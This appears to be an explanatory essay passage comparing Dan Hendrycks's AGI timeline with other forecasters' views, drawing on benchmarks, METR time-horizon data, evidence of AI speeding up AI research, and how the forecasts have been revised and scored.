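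A high score on the index would still not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a real job is working out what needs doing. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

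### Memory, vision and a call to pause

By autumn 2026, some prominent people in the industry thought AGI had already arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said so in September after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

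Hendrycks's definition can be used to check such claims, but only once someone has scored the model in question. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. Earlier that year, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4, working as an agent, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

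Models have become dramatically better at reasoning since 2025. GPT-5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles that o1 had struggled with, and its more expensive Pro version scored about 18%. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so it has to work out the goal and the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes the higher figure. GPT-5 had lost three points for reasoning, all on working out hidden rules, and a model this good at ARC-AGI-3 would probably recover most of them. These results seem to support Khoja and Hiscott's bet on ordinary progress.

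Astra scored far higher when it could keep its earlier thinking, which suggests that developers can make a lot of progress by managing what is in a model's context window. Hendrycks and his co-authors had called this kind of workaround a "capability contortion". They argued that a long context window would not be enough for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. Todd similarly observed that models were still worse than almost all people at learning from experience that no longer fits in the window.

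If the definition were applied today, an agent that writes down what it learns and looks it up later could recall a name or a shopping list, and so might earn many of the 10 points for memory storage. Henning doesn't consider this continual learning, which he thinks also requires getting better at things through experience. The AGI Score could therefore rise steeply before anyone makes the breakthrough that Hendrycks thought AGI needed.

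At the New York Times DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs to stop progress towards more powerful AI, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would spend the pause making them more secure. Constantin reports that Hendrycks had once preferred narrow technical rules but had concluded, after companies blocked them for years, that something blunter was necessary. He expected 2027 to be a very interesting year for regulation.

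His support for a pause is weak evidence about his timeline. He presumably thought the next generation of models could be dangerous, but he had believed since 2023 that AI could be dangerous well before it reached AGI. Max Hodak, a Neuralink co-founder on the same panel, said that today's models already count as AGI and that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". If governments did enforce one, it would probably delay AGI by Hendrycks's definition, and AGI might not arrive this decade even if he had been right about how close the technology was.

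## How his view compares with other forecasters'

When Hendrycks wrote in October 2025 that AGI "could easily" arrive this decade, other well-informed people were giving dates from 2026 to the mid-2030s. They disagreed about how fast AI was improving, and they were also forecasting different things.

### Forecasts from 2025

Anthropic gave the earliest dates. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made that forecast, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said much the same that September. That autumn, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance. He thought such AI was plausible within five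 years and more likely than not within ten.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a median of 2029 for AGI in a September interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He put the chance of AGI within a decade at 80 to 90%. In October, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away, as Khoja and Hiscott noted. In a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) earlier in the year, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026) in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

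| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities | Unlikely within a year; "could easily" this decade | Forecast for the year, possibility for the decade |
| Amodei and Clark | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most or many fields | Late 2026 or 2027 | Expectation, no probability |
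| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2029 | Median |
| Greenblatt | AI at least as capable as Anthropic's "powerful AI" | By about 2035 | More likely than not |
| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | Rough estimate |
| Marcus | AGI | None | Objection to short timelines |
| AAAI respondents | AGI from scaling current approaches | None | 76% thought it unlikely |

Hendrycks's statement doesn't strictly contradict any of the others. Someone who expects AGI around 2035 may still give it a fair chance by 2030. He was furthest from Anthropic, since he thought even adult-level AI was unlikely by October 2026. But Greenblatt took Anthropic's forecast to mean a roughly 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and so a somewhat lower chance by October 2026, though he presumed it was still more than 25%. Anthropic could therefore also have thought powerful AI less likely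 than not by October 2026.

Anthropic's best argument was the recent pace of progress. In early 2024 AI agents could barely program on their own, and by late 2025 they were fairly good at it. Another improvement of that size might have automated much of AI engineering, which would have sped up everything else.

Kokotajlo relied on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and he thought it was doubling about every six months. He expected that models able to do month-long tasks could probably automate AI research.

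Karpathy had led AI work on Tesla's self-driving cars, where going from impressive demonstrations to something reliable took many years. He also thought models lacked several basic abilities, including continual learning. Hendrycks named continual learning as an obstacle too, so the two disagreed mainly about how long it would take to overcome.

### The conversation with Kokotajlo and Marcus

Hendrycks, Kokotajlo and Gary Marcus had already argued about AGI in June 2025, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was then 2028, based on trends in compute. Marcus objected that researchers still hadn't solved basic problems of cognition that he had described in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

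Marcus mainly argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. More data makes the failures rarer but doesn't remove the cause, so a general-purpose model trained on many chess books may still attempt an illegal move. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. The three also discussed whether giving models tools could fill such gaps, and how much to trust benchmark scores when test questions may have leaked into the training data.

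The show's description gives no date for AGI from Marcus. It introduces Hendrycks as arguing that there are "only years, not decades" left to prevent catastrophe. That is a deadline for action rather than a date for AGI, since he thought AI could cause a catastrophe before it reached AGI.

Four months later, Hendrycks and Marcus published a definition of AGI together. They could agree on it because it lists abilities without specifying how hard the missing ones will be to build. Hendrycks could regard GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage as a single unsolved problem, while Marcus could regard it as a symptom of a flawed design.

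Other people's disagreements come more from differing definitions of AGI. In 2026 Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, without defining it, while the philosopher Toby Ord argued in July that it might be more than a decade away. No experiment can show which definition is correct, but scoring a current model on Hendrycks's ten abilities would show how much of the dispute is about words. If the model got 75% and Huang still called it AGI, he and Hendrycks might agree entirely about what it can do.

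### One breakthrough or a new paradigm

Khoja and Hiscott divide AI advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" like the first reasoning models, and larger "paradigm shifts" like pretrained transformers. Hendrycks expected continual learning to need one breakthrough, probably from within deep learning, while Marcus expects AGI to need a paradigm shift.

Amodei supported the more optimistic view in August 2025. He suggested that developers might train models to learn especially well from their context, or even let models update their own weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned) during a conversation. He said both approaches were close to ideas researchers already had. Amodei knows more than most outsiders about what his company has tried, but he also has a commercial interest in sounding confident.

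The AAAI survey is evidence against the view that bigger versions of current models will be enough for AGI. It seems to support Marcus, but it doesn't count against Hendrycks, who also thought that AGI needed a breakthrough and so could have answered "unlikely" along with the 76%.

One informative test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for several weeks and see whether it improves as a new employee would, without losing its old skills. If a neural network did this by updating its own weights, that would be strong evidence for Hendrycks's view. If well-funded attempts kept failing for years, Marcus's position would look better. An agent that succeeded by keeping detailed notes would be harder to interpret, because its network would be of a familiar kind, as Hendrycks expected, but its memory would consist of explicit symbols stored outside the network.

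### From benchmarks to real work

METR's time horizons have grown faster than forecasters in 2025 expected. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the six-month doubling time that Kokotajlo cited, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about 10 hours by then. Greenblatt's extrapolation gave 16 hours by the end of 2026. These comparisons are rough because the tasks changed, but growth was clearly faster than forecast.

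Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past the easier range.

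A more serious problem is that models may do much worse when success is hard to check. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with extrapolations from METR's. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Greenblatt had allowed for a gap in 2025 but guessed it was only a factor of two, using a 50% success rate.

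Models also fell short on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Hendrycks can accept all of this because he kept economic value out of his definition of AGI, and the Remote Labor Index had already shown a similar gap in 2025. The gap is a bigger problem for anyone who converts METR's time horizons directly into a date for automated research.

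Researchers could track benchmarks and real tasks side by side for a few years to find out whether the gap between them is only a delay. OpenAI's 46% was double its figure for March 2026, so performance on real tasks is also improving quickly, from a lower base.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Better models can do more research, which may produce better models sooner. If each round is faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, and AGI could come much earlier than past trends suggest. Hendrycks described this process in 2023 and took the danger seriously. But in 2024 he credited most AI progress to compute and data, which suggests that a shortage of chips could slow the process.

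The best evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that the company's AI was improving at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. However, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

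METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that anyone can examine. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of task AI does best.

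Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious about whether it would compound. He thought the report strongly supported an earlier date for automated AI research, but only moderately supported an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute would stop AI from helping much, but the shortage could still limit progress later. The deciding evidence would be whether progress keeps accelerating when growth in the supply of compute does not speed up.

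### How the others had moved by late 2026

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's published median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2027 in late 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in early 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. One reason for the later dates was a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up.

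In spring, Kokotajlo (2026) reversed course in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moving his median about a year and a half earlier. He cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All six authors, including Kokotajlo, now thought AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

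These numbers are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. The group decided in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its members hadn't previously agreed on whether to assume this.

Journalists have often misreported the group's changes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its authors considered that the single most likely year, or mode, but their medians were later because they also gave some weight to much later dates. Several newspapers compared the old mode with a later median or model output, which made the shift look larger than it was. Voss, for example, wrote that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026, but Kokotajlo had just put it at December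 2030.

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He did not predict that it would happen, and his estimate does not contradict Ord, since someone could share it and still think that AGI might take more than a decade.

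In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Even so, the two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different.

### Which forecasts have fared best

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other questions) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

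This record favours people with short timelines, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. Todd scored measures such as benchmark results and company revenue, and someone could have badly underestimated both while being right that AGI would take until 2035. Anthropic's forecast will be the first of the 2025 forecasts that can be checked. Greenblatt proposed counting it as false if, by July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, most other research that people can do remotely, or the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs.

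Hendrycks forecast that AGI was unlikely within a year, and that year ended in October 2026. He was probably right by his definition of AGI, since models still learned poorly from experience. But Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Karpathy and Marcus would all have agreed with the forecast, so it does little to show whose view was best.

Nobody can score Hendrycks's claim about the decade because he never said what probability he meant by "could easily." A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Hendrycks meant 80%, he would score 0.04 if AGI arrived in time and 0.64 if it didn't. If he meant 30%, the scores would be 0.49 and 0.09. Greenblatt also called powerful AI plausible within five years, but he added that it was more likely than not within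 ten, which readers can check in 2035.
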